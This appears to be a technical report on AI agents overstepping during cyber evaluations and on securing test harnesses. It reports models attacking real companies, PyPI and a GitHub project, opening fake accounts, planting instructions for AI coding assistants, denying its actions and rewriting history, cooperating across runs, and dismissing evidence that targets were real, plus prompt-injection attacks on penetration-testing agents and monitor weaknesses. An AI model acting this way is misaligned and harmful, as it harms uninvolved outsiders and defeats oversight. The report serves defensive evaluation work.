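Reserved domain endings also look artificial, and testers want to know what a model would do against a realistic target. They can recover most of the realism by registering an ordinary domain and pointing it at their own server. Stray attacks will then hit that server, as long as the registration doesn't lapse.

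Better names would probably have protected the company that Opus 4.7 attacked and the website in OpenAI's case. They would not have protected PyPI or the organisations that the other two Claude models broke into, because those models were not led to their targets by a name.

### Simulated name servers and registries

Realistic exercises need some of the internet's services, and the agent will use the real ones if it can reach them and has no substitute. Name lookup is the simplest to replace. The tester runs a name server inside the exercise that resolves the fictional names and returns "no such name" for everything else. Firewall rules also have to block outside name servers, or the agent can query one of those instead. The simulated server makes the fictional names work, but it doesn't block internet access, because an agent that already has a numerical address doesn't need a name server.

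Package registries take more work. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing the missing package was the intended solution to the Mythos 5 exercise, but considers it plausible. If it was, the exercise needed a registry that accepts uploads, and the only one the model could find was the real PyPI. A local registry would have let the model publish the package safely. The tester would load it with copies of ordinary packages, let the agent register and upload, and have the fictional employee's machine install from it.

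Unlike OpenAI's package proxy, such a registry must never fetch missing packages from outside. The agent can then install only what the tester loaded beforehand. This can lower the score on a test of hacking skill, so the tester has to choose the packages carefully.

### Ending the run

If a probe reaches the internet, the harness should first cut the connection at a point outside the agent's control, then freeze the machines so that investigators can examine them, and then call a person. An email alert alone offers no protection while its recipient is asleep.

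Anthropic's records show that this would have given more time to respond. Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 and published its package around action 1,400. The research model started testing whether its internet connection was real around action 597 and began breaking into other machines at action 772. Opus 4.7's container was online from the beginning, so a probe before the start would have prevented all four runs.

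Anthropic has since built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. When the company ran its monitors on the old transcripts, this type of monitor reliably caught the behaviour. An existing monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A connectivity probe avoids this problem because it doesn't read the model's reasoning.

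A harness can also check every few minutes that the target still responds, and stop the run if it doesn't. This would have ended the research model's run and the Opus 4.6 run before either model started looking elsewhere. The harness can also give the model a way to quit. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment was broken. When the replay started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The Opus 4.6 run suggests that testers should try the quit command themselves to make sure it works before they rely on it.

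### The arithmetic of reading transcripts

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. With faults this rare, sampling is a poor way to find them. The July search identified six damaging runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains at least one of them is

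1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. For an even chance, the same formula requires about 16,300 transcripts. It assumes that a reviewer may draw the same transcript twice. Without repeats the figure is about 15,400, which is still 11% of the total. A 95% chance takes about 55,400.

These figures overstate how well sampling works in one respect, because four of the six runs were the same exercise going wrong in the same way. The PyPI attack happened in only one run, so a sample of 1,000 had a 0.7% chance of including it, and a reviewer would have had to read half of all the transcripts for a 50% chance of seeing it. The reviewer would also have had to recognise the attack despite the model's repeated assurances that nothing was real.

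In another respect, the 4% figure probably understates the chance of discovering the fault. It is based only on the six runs that did damage. Other runs may have used the internet harmlessly, and any of those would have revealed the open connection to a reviewer who was looking for it. The size of the difference can't be estimated without knowing how many runs went online.

A connectivity probe avoids the problem because it tests for the open path itself, whether or not the agent uses it. It works as well in a run where the agent did nothing wrong as in one of the six. The first probe finds a misconfiguration that affects every run of an exercise, and probing each run also finds one that affects only one run in a hundred. A probe can still miss a path it doesn't try, so the list of machines and credentials it tries matters more than how often it runs. Transcripts remain useful for finding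 out what an agent did and whom to notify.

### Harness failure or model failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's dispositions. The argument is reasonable, though limited. Anthropic had told its models they were offline and instructed them to attack. Hacking exercises are full of realistic detail, so a convincing website could still have been part of the test. None of the models pursued a goal of its own, and the most recent one stopped when it recognised a real company.

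The four Opus 4.7 runs are hard to explain by a false belief about being in a simulation. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but the model never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic later replayed the decisive moment with small changes. The model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays of the original version. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access cut it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The model lacked a clear statement that the company was off limits, which the harness could have supplied, and this partly supports the July view. But the model almost never asked whether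 it had permission, and when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it said every time that nobody had.

Mythos 5 is the harder case. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then it dismissed that possibility. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. Inserting stronger evidence that the systems were real, just before the model committed to its plan, made it far more likely to write that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

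The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, now looks less reassuring. When replayed from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In September Anthropic withdrew its earlier judgement because it now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It describes two failings in the models: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and they were willing to do harm to finish it. It also maintains that none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network. These positions can both be true, since the open network let the models reach real companies and their failings led some of them to carry on once they had good reason to stop. Constantin treats the affair as a matter of managing suppliers, which accounts for the open network but not for the four runs in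 which Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real.

Most of the evidence about how the models behaved comes from Anthropic, which was examining its own products and relied heavily on other models to grade the results. That evidence also comes from very few original runs. METR's investigation, with access to staff and transcripts, should provide a better test.

The dispute matters to people who run tests because it affects how much they can expect a better prompt to achieve. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. This is a clear improvement, and the Opus 4.7 replays support it. With Mythos 5, however, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. These runs lasted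 more than a thousand actions, so an instruction at the top of the prompt may have much less effect by the time it matters.

Models also differ a great deal in how they respond to the same faulty set-up. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope, and an automated tester tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. The absolute rates mean little, because the models that did harm generally believed, correctly, that the environment was fake. But the gap between models is large, and a team testing an unreleased model doesn't yet know where in that range the model falls, so it has to build the network for a model like Mythos 5.

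## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber range: internet access left on by choice

UK AISI's staff deliberately connected their test machines to the internet. In July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine until it retrieved the flag or used up its budget. Agents started inside the target network on one range and had to find their own way in on the other, harder one, according to *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), a summary of the institute's technical report by a researcher at the security company NeuralTrust.

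The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. It turned off the developers' misuse filters and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

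The remaining five models did not overstep in 44 runs combined, but each had only about nine runs. A model that overstepped as often as GPT-5.6 Sol would have about a three-in-four chance of completing nine runs without overstepping.

### An attack on the wrong project

The worst run was on the harder range, and Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from the technical report that covers 34.5 hours of it. The agent wrongly concluded that something in the exercise was checking GitHub. It searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a real but unrelated project. It planned to get malicious code accepted into that project and wait for the exercise's machines to install it.

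GitHub's check for human users blocked the agent's first attempt to register, but the agent found another way and opened several accounts. It submitted the code as a fix for a crash and used a second account to recommend it. It also hid an instruction for AI coding assistants in a bug report, and sent messages and files to two developers under invented names.

Another GitHub user was suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated container. The agent briefly controlled the container, explored it, and left after deciding it wasn't part of the target. When the user warned the project publicly, the agent denied everything and rewrote the history of its changes. It also planned to post a supporting comment from its other account a few minutes later, so that the comment would look independent. The maintainer rejected the code.

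UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. A volunteer maintainer and a cautious stranger prevented it, and neither had agreed to take part in a test.

### What the virtual machines protected

The virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, but no agent attacked those systems or tried to break out, so the incident is poor evidence of how well the barrier would have held. The barrier probably made the clean-up easier, since the institute could isolate the affected machines, whereas OpenAI had to rebuild a whole cluster.

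The agents could contact each other despite the virtual machines, because all of them could reach GitHub. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that agents in separate runs found each other there and began to cooperate. One wrote rules to keep the others from using up a shared request quota and asked them to post any solutions they found.

### An alert from the wrong monitor

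On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious submission on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

The response was fast, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. The alert also depended on the agent using Tor, which it did to get around restrictions on GitHub. Tor traffic stands out, while an ordinary encrypted connection to GitHub looks much like a tool download, which the test allowed. An agent that met no restrictions might therefore have gone unnoticed for longer.

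Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. Open internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests, so staff also began scanning about 40,000 earlier samples for similar behaviour.

### Realism against isolation

The institute left internet access on for two reasons. First, agents need tools, and a tester who chooses them in advance may give away the intended solution or leave out something a capable model would have used. Second, real attackers are online, so a test without internet access may understate what a model could do for them. Understating this would be a serious error for a government body that exists to warn of dangerous capabilities. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, quoted in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), defends such testing because attackers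 will use the models whether or not anyone has tested them.

Schneier's argument supports testing but doesn't show that the test has to run on the open internet. Pignati notes that agents could solve both ranges offline. So they needed the connection only for tools, and a local copy could have supplied most of them.

Open internet access also spoiled some of the measurements. An agent that spends more than a day on an unrelated software project reveals little about how well it performs on the range. Testers normally calculate success rates as if each run were independent, which is wrong if agents share accounts and ask each other for answers.

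The timing is also hard to defend, because OpenAI had announced its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face four days before the first of these actions. On the same day as that announcement, UK AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. Willison considers the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given an open network and disabled filters. The institute accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

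The UK AI Security Institute now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened its network controls, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

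How much the new rule changes depends on what counts as a justification. "Attackers have internet access" applies to every cyber test, so it would have justified the July runs too. A stricter rule would require the tester to name what the agent needs from the internet and explain why a copy inside the test network wouldn't work.

Later work suggests that isolation reduces realism less than the institute once assumed, at least for studying this kind of behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the evaluation with simulated outsiders. Mythos 5 often attacked them and, as in the real incident, often reasoned on invalid grounds that they were part of the test. In a separate simulation in September, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of the same type more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

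Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. So although a model may behave worse when it thinks nobody is real, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously, even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one.

### Why live monitoring is hard

No monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect. According to Pignati's summary, the technical report describes such monitoring as difficult in cyber tests because authorised and unauthorised actions both look like hacking, so a monitor that searches for attacks will flag much of what the tester wants the agents to do.

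A monitor that searches for attack traffic would also miss some of the agent's worst actions, because they looked harmless. These included opening an account, proposing a fix for a crash and writing to a developer.

With this much activity, even a monitor with a low error rate would raise many false alarms. The 122 runs averaged about 1,740 messages each. If half of those were actions by the agent and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 1,060 false alarms, or nearly nine per run. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and if each one stopped the run automatically, hardly any run would finish.

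Reading the model's reasoning is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue because the plans involved social engineering and account compromise, before the summary resumed. The part a monitor most needs is therefore missing from the summary, although a harness could treat such a refusal as an alarm.

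When an agent's history grows too long, a model summarizes it, and the summary can turn a suspicion that somebody is real into a flat statement that the person is simulated. A monitor that accepts the agent's own account of what it is doing will then accept this mistake.

An action's target, and whether the action changes anything there, are usually better evidence of whether it is authorised than how aggressive it looks or how the model explains it. In July, the agents had permission to attack only systems inside the range, and outside it they needed only to read and download. A harness can therefore treat any upload, login or message to an outside system as unauthorised without judging its purpose. UK AISI is also building monitors that use language models to review actions before they run, and these can focus on cases the rule does not cover.

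### Building partial access

In October, UK AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". Some forms of partial access can meet that standard, but others only reduce the risk.

A **read-only mirror** is a server inside the test network that holds copies of software packages, hacking tools and documentation, which the tester updates between runs. Like a local package registry, it never fetches anything at an agent's request, and agents can't write to it. If a mirror had been the agents' only connection, none of the 19 actions could have reached an outsider.

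A smaller mirror makes the test less realistic. From a dozen hand-picked tools, the agent could infer which techniques to try, while a complete copy of a large public archive gives away very little. With either mirror, the agent can't get code published yesterday or search for an obscure project that the tester didn't think to copy.

A mirror may also make agents less likely to improvise. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of OpenAI's incident. Of 35 agents that lacked a key, 11 posted requests for it on a channel they hadn't been assigned. When the researchers listed a mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted. The test was offline and covered only one step, so it doesn't show that a well-stocked mirror would have kept Mythos 5 away from GitHub if the connection had stayed open.

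If the task needs live material, the tester can block every path out of the worker except one gateway outside the virtual machine, which only allows connections to destinations on an allowlist. The gateway should look up each domain name itself, because an agent could otherwise pair an approved name with a different address. It also has to check redirects, since download sites often pass requests on to another host.

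An allowlist like this would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service. It probably wouldn't have blocked the malicious submission, because testers would likely have allowed GitHub, which hosts many hacking tools. An allowlist also prevents the agent from following a lead to an unexpected site, as a skilled attacker would.

An allowlist can permit downloads from GitHub and refuse uploads only if the gateway decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on. For this to work, the tester installs a certificate in the worker so that the worker trusts the gateway.

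Web requests usually use the GET method for reading and POST for submitting, but a rule that allows only GET is too crude. Git, the standard program for copying and sharing code, uses POST even for downloads over the web, so the tester has to allow Git's download operation and refuse its upload operation. Some sites also make changes in response to GET requests, and an agent can send data out by putting it in the address it requests. The gateway therefore needs rules for each site, and the tester should mirror any site that is too complicated to write rules for.

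With such rules, the agent could have read the project's code but could not have submitted code, filed the bug report or posted comments. The rules also stop sites with forms or logins from working, and some tools fail because they reject the gateway's certificate.

**No account creation.** When a test needs interactive sites, the tester can at least block sign-up pages and the disposable email services that agents use to register. This would have stopped the agent that opened the GitHub accounts, but it would not have kept later agents from reusing an account whose access token an earlier agent had left in public. The gateway should therefore also strip passwords, keys and login cookies from every request.

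Real attackers often open fake accounts, so a tester may want to measure how well a model does this. The tester can do so on a private code-sharing server, with scripts or another model playing the maintainers.

**Rate limits** at the gateway can cap how many requests or how much data an agent sends in an hour. They would have done little in July, because one submission and a few messages were enough to endanger people. They are more useful against mass scanning like that done by Anthropic's research model, and they give responders more time. They barely reduce realism if the large downloads come from a mirror.

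**Written scope.** The July prompts named the target machines and the goal but did not prohibit anything on the internet. Schneier told Inside AI Policy that the model had clearly gone beyond its assignment without breaking any explicit prohibition. In several runs the scope was also wrong, because the prompt for the harder range excluded the real entry point and an agent that obeyed it could not succeed. This error can't fully explain why agents overstepped, since some did so in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

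A good scope statement lists the machines that the agent may attack and puts everything else off limits. If the agent has internet access, the statement should say what the access is for and rule out creating accounts, contacting people, publishing anything and using outsiders' credentials. The agent also needs permission to stop and report that it is stuck. Before the first run, a colleague should try to solve the task while following the statement literally, which would have exposed the error in July.

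OpenAI's results with production prompts suggest that clear instructions might have prevented much of this behaviour, but they can't guarantee anything. They also change what the test measures. If a tester wants to know whether a model respects unstated limits, the instructions can't state them, so that test should run in a closed simulation.

Before the run, the tester sets **live stop conditions**, which are events that will end it. For the July ranges, these could have included an attempt to reach Tor, a visit to a sign-up page, an upload to an outside host and a message to a real address. When one occurs, the gateway refuses the request and the harness ends the run, as it would if a connectivity probe got out. None of these events should be part of the test, so false alarms should be far rarer than with a monitor designed to detect bad intentions.

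The worst run would have ended when the agent first tried to register on GitHub, before it had contacted any developers. Some other runs would end over a trivial mistake, such as following a link to a sign-up page, and the tester would lose the result. For such mild events, the gateway can block the first attempt and stop the run only if the agent tries again.

### Callback servers and other outside services

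The same rules apply to more ordinary tests. Red teams often test whether a hidden instruction can make an agent send data to an attacker. To prove that the data left, they use a callback server, a web server that records every request it receives. The hidden instruction contains the server's address, and if the agent obeys, the server logs the time, source and data of the request.

Free public callback services are convenient, but they give a third party a copy of the data. This risk is greatest when the attack works, because the agent may send something real that the tester didn't know it could read. The tester should therefore own the server. If the agent runs on the team's own machines, the server can sit inside the test network, and the worker needs no internet access.

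If another company hosts the agent, the callback server has to be public, and the team should put it on a domain it will keep registered for years. Hostile test emails and files tend to remain in old mailboxes and repositories. If the domain lapsed, anyone who bought it would receive whatever later agents sent there.

The worker's allowlist should contain only the callback server and the other destinations the test needs. Each payload gets its own random string in the callback address, so the tester can tell which payload led to a request. The tester also plants a made-up record, such as a fictitious customer number, and counts the attack as successful only if that record reaches the server. A request without the record proves little, because mail scanners and chat programs often open links automatically.

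The test should stop if the server receives anything other than the planted record, because the agent may have sent real information. It should also stop if a request comes from a system outside the test, because the payload has probably escaped.

Using the tester's own server makes the test somewhat less realistic, because an agent may distrust an unfamiliar domain but still send data to a popular file-sharing site. Real attackers use such sites partly for this reason. On a closed network, the tester can point the popular site's domain name at the callback server and install a matching certificate. This isn't possible when another company hosts the agent, so the test may need the real service.

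In that case the tester needs written permission from the service's operator, covering the accounts, the type of payload and the dates, with a contact on each side who can stop the test. The team should use only its own accounts and keep payloads in private areas, where other people's agents won't read them. An operator can give permission only for its own systems. GitHub confirmed that some of the July actions broke its terms of service. Even with GitHub's consent, the test would have needed the agreement of the developers the agent tried to deceive.

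## Twelve penetration-testing agents attacked by their own targets

The agents in the July incidents attacked systems they should have left alone. A system under test can also harm the tester, because the agent probing it reads its pages, downloads its files and sometimes runs them. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026), a survey of threats to such agents, describes hostile material from the target as the most realistic danger to them.

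A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Testers can now hand much of this work to an agent. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) audited 12 popular open-source tools that do it. The attacker in the audit controls only the system under test, knows nothing about the tester or the tool, and aims to run code on the tester's own machine, the host.

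The researchers kept the tools' default configurations but turned on any optional sandbox or guardrail (an automatic check that blocks forbidden actions). They also assumed the tester resets the worker after every job and has changed the default passwords. Few of the tools enforce or suggest such a reset, so a typical installation may be easier to attack than the audited one.

The findings also matter to teams whose targets are harmless. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a harness that can contain an agent controlled by an attacker can also contain one that goes wrong by itself. This is mostly right, but OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory that its maker had not yet fixed, so a harness that passes an audit by four people might still fail to contain a very capable model.

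### Earlier attacks on hacking agents

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes an early version of the attack, built as a defence. Its program, Mantis, protects a server by adding fake services with obvious weaknesses. When an agent breaks into one, Mantis puts hidden instructions in the reply. It waits for the break-in because that shows the visitor is hostile, and because an agent is easier to steer when its attack appears to be working.

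The instructions lead the agent either to give the defender control of the attacker's machine or to explore an endless tree of fake folders, running up its owner's model fees. The researchers tested this on three agents and three easy practice machines, repeating each set-up ten times. They report a success rate above 95%, although Mantis succeeded in only eight of ten runs in a couple of set-ups.

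A year later, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used a hostile web server to send hidden instructions to CAI, an open-source hacking tool from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. They tried 14 variants ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts worked, in about 20 seconds on average. CAI already labelled the server's replies as data, but the researchers say this backfired because the model took the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

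Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then added four layers of defence: a container for the agent's commands, a filter for suspicious text in server replies, a block on writing certain scripts, and further checks on the model's input and output. Another 140 attempts all failed. But these attempts used the same 14 attack variants as before, and a filter that catches known attacks may miss new ones. They call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to create ways around it.

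According to Alias Robotics' *Security Automation*, version 1.0.4 of CAI strengthened its prompt security in April 2026. Two months later, Pasquini and colleagues reported that they could still reach the host through CAI. They had found that current models recognise most hidden instructions, so they used an attack that contains none. A filter that looks for such instructions therefore can't detect it.

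### From a downloaded file to the tester's machine

The attack starts with a file on the target that looks useful for the test. The agent downloads the file, inspects it and runs it in the worker, which gives the attacker control of the worker. Running unfamiliar programs is an ordinary part of penetration testing, so a rule against it would also block legitimate work.

The attacker tries to use the worker to reach the orchestrator and its keys. The attacker may also find records of earlier tests, which can contain other clients' passwords and unfixed weaknesses. An attacker who gets no further than the worker can still use it to attack somebody else, and the traffic will appear to come from the tester.

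Resetting the worker would end the attack, so the attacker tries to leave something that survives the reset. In what Pasquini and colleagues call hard persistence, the attacker changes the tool's own code or settings. In soft persistence, the attacker plants instructions in the agent's long-term memory or saved skills and depends on the model to follow them in a later session. The last stage is to escape the container onto the host.

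| What the attacker could do | Tools affected | Tools not affected |
|---|---|---|
| Run code in the worker and use it for any purpose | 12 | None |
| Take secrets | 11 | STRIX |
| Change the tool's code or settings to survive a reset | 10 | Artemis, STRIX |
| Reach the host in some form | 10 | Artemis, STRIX |

Three of the ten tools in the last row (METATRON, nebula and xalgorix) have no sandbox, so the attacker is on the host as soon as the file runs. In RedAmon, the attacker reached the host's network but could not run arbitrary code on the host. The paper gives two counts of the tools in which the attacker could do so, eight in its text and nine in its summary table. The extra tool in the table seems to be PentestGPT, which is missing from the paper's list of sandbox escapes.

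STRIX, the most popular of the 12 agents on GitHub, did best. The researchers found no reliable way past its worker, though one may exist.

Most targets don't attack the agents testing them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents, including Artemis, on a live network. A member of the research team watched every run and could stop it, while the target's IT staff monitored the network. No agent left its scope or was diverted by hostile content. But the target's owner was cooperating with the study, so this is weak evidence of how the agents would handle a hostile target. A human watcher might also have missed the audit's files, since the models inspected them and found nothing wrong.

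### The large test

To measure how often the first step works, the researchers rebuilt the instructions and main tools of ten of the products in a common framework. They left out Artemis and nebula, which they could not reproduce faithfully. They paired each rebuilt agent with each of six models and ran every pair once against each of three decoy targets, for a total of 180 runs. Every run had fresh containers and a limit of 70 turns. The hostile file left a marker when it ran, so the researchers could score the results automatically.

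The agents executed the file in 176 of the 180 runs, or 97.8%. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 executed it every time. The four exceptions were three runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one with GPT-5.5, in which the model refused to start the penetration test. Every agent that started the test executed the file, even though the researchers had told the agents that the environment was untrusted.

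That result depends on three decoys, all designed by the researchers. The runs were also less varied than their number suggests, because the ten agents shared a framework and the same six models. With one run per combination, the test can't show how much results vary between runs of the same combination. The 97.8% measures how well a carefully prepared attack works on models from the first half of 2026, and testers can't use it to estimate their chance of meeting such an attack.

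The large test covers only the first step. The researchers studied the later stages in the tools themselves and recorded each tool's exact version, so others can check the flaws in the public code. Such checks matter because all four researchers work for Cracken, which sells an AI system for simulated attacks. Cracken has a commercial interest in showing that free alternatives are unsafe, and the audit did not include its own product.

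The researchers also released BlackSea, an open-source defence based on their attack. Anyone can install it or Mantis, so a red team may now encounter decoys that attack its agents even on a cooperative client's network. Testers should ask the client about such defences before they start.

### Folders that both sides can write to

Many tools pass the worker's results to the tester through a folder that the worker and the orchestrator share. This is dangerous when the worker can change files there that the orchestrator later loads as code or settings. PentestGPT kept its control program's settings in storage that the worker could change. PentestAgent shared a settings folder on the host. In RedAmon, the shared folder contained source code, so an attacker's changes survived a rebuild of the worker.

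Pasquini and colleagues recommend sharing no folders. Instead, the orchestrator gets one narrow tool that copies a file out of the worker into an isolated folder, where a scanner or a person can check it. If the worker needs to read a setting, the tester can supply a read-only copy. Files copied out of the worker are still dangerous, whether a tester opens them on the laptop or a scoring program runs them.

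### Internal interfaces without a login

An orchestrator often has an interface that receives requests from its web page or other parts of the tool. Developers may not require a login because they expect only trusted local programs to use the interface. But if the worker can reach the interface's network, an attacker who controls the worker can reach it too.

AIRecon accepted chat messages through an interface like this. The model received the attacker's message as a user request, so it had no reason to apply the caution it might apply to text from a web page. RedAmon protected some of its interfaces with a key, but it also gave the worker that key, which gave access to every user's stored sessions.

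Testers can fix this by putting the worker and the orchestrator on separate networks and allowing only the connections they need. Each interface should also require a secret that the worker never receives. If the tester gets one measure wrong, the other still limits the damage.

AIRecon also had a tool that ran the model's code on the host instead of in the worker. The audit recommends running as few tools as possible in the orchestrator and keeping those few simple. Even a tool that only saves a report can be dangerous if the model chooses the file name and the tool doesn't check where the file will be saved.

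Two flaws in CAI support this advice. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25130* describes a file-search tool that CAI ran without asking the user because it classed the command as safe. An attacker could use the tool to run other commands on the host. CAI's developers have written a fix. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-302* (2026) lists a flaw of the same type, rated critical, in CAI's tool for logging in to remote machines. Stronger prompt security would make such flaws harder to reach, but they are in ordinary code, and fixing them means changing that code.

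### Workers on the host's network

Docker normally gives each container its own network. Port scanners and some other hacking tools have to build unusual network packets, so developers grant their containers extra permissions. CAI, DarkMoon and AIRecon also ran a container directly on the host's network. Code in such a container can reach services that normally accept connections only from the host itself, including an orchestrator with no login.

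Only a few tools need these permissions, and the developer knows in advance which ones. The audit therefore proposes giving each of these tools its own container with only the permissions it needs. The agent can have the port scanner scan an address and choose from a few common options, but it can't run its own code in the scanner's container. The interface must omit any option that would let the scanner run a script.

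A badly designed interface can undo this protection. *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli's slides on an earlier stage of the audit, notes that RedAmon already had a dedicated container for port scanning, but that an attacker could abuse the interface that controlled it.

### Access to the container engine

Programs control Docker through a connection called the Docker socket. Docker normally runs with full administrator rights, so anyone who can use the socket can create a container with access to the host's entire disk. The container boundary then offers no protection, even if the kernel has no flaws. DarkMoon and PentAGI both gave the agent's container access to the socket. PentAGI's example settings turned that access on, so testers who followed its quick-start instructions were exposed without choosing to be.

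The same mistake is easy to make in a tool built for safety. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) is the developer's account of a sandbox that also passed the socket through by default. The documentation warned that this was dangerous, but the developer later concluded that a dangerous default is a vulnerability even when it is documented. Users now have to turn the access on themselves, and they see a warning. A later version may filter the socket so that the agent can share only folders it can already write to.

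Testers can also run the workers on a second server, which the main server controls over an encrypted connection, as PentAGI's *Distributed Setup* explains. An attacker who escapes from a worker is then on a machine that doesn't hold the model keys. But PentAGI describes this as an advanced option, and most users will probably keep the standard installation.

*Cochise* (2026), a research harness for penetration-testing agents, is designed with a similar separation, keeping its code and logs on one machine and running the agent's commands on another. This prevents the agent from accidentally deleting its own logs and makes it harder for an attacker to get back to the harness. The design still treats the machine running the commands as trustworthy, but the audit gives good reason not to trust it.

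Repairs to the standard version of PentAGI have been slow. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported a sandbox flaw in the tool's Docker code. A proposed fix was then waiting for the developers to accept it. In mid-November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14784* still listed no fixed version. The flaw affects the part of the tool that creates and controls the containers, but neither notice connects it to the audit.

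### Keys beside the worker

Several of the tools run the orchestrator and the worker in the same container, so an attacker who controls the worker can immediately read the model key. In the earlier CAI study, a hostile page got the agent to send its environment variables, including an API key, to the attacker.

Only the orchestrator calls the model, so the orchestrator and its keys can be moved out of the worker's container without losing functionality. Some hacking tools need their own keys. For those, the orchestrator can add the key and forward the request, much like the proxy Anthropic recommends running outside the agent's environment.

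### An architecture for a malicious model

Pasquini and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model immune to deception, especially one whose job includes running unfamiliar programs. Their proposed architecture assumes that the model may behave maliciously and that an attacker will eventually control the worker, and it limits the damage either can do.

For example, to probe a client's web server, a tester first enters the permitted addresses in the orchestrator, which runs in its own container. The orchestrator passes the list to an egress proxy, a gateway outside the worker that carries all the worker's traffic. When the model issues a port-scan command, the orchestrator sends it to the scanner's dedicated container. Other commands run in an ordinary worker that has no secrets and no special permissions.

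The worker can return information in two ways. Command output comes back through one channel, and files come back through the copying tool and are checked before the orchestrator accepts them. The orchestrator treats everything from the worker as potentially hostile, because crafted output could exploit a flaw in the code that reads it. STRIX had a mild version of this problem. It marked off the worker's output with text labels, but hostile output could break out of them and reach the model as if the user had written it. The model provider's own format for tool results is safer than home-made labels.

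When the job is finished, the tester destroys the worker and starts the next job with a clean one.

The egress proxy replaces a type of guardrail that failed throughout the audit. Seven of the 12 tools had guardrails, all of which checked the commands that the model proposed. RedAmon, for example, barred its agent from contacting about 150 sensitive domains. Attackers who control the worker can run commands there directly, so those commands bypass the orchestrator's checks and don't appear in the tool's display. A proxy outside the worker checks the worker's traffic, whoever sends it, and only the tester can change the proxy's list.

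Pasquini and Bazyli sum up part of this approach in the rule that the model should never decide when to enforce a policy. They describe a coding agent that first ran a hostile file inside a sandbox. The file produced a false error message, which led the agent to run it again outside the sandbox. The sandbox had worked, but the agent could choose not to use it.

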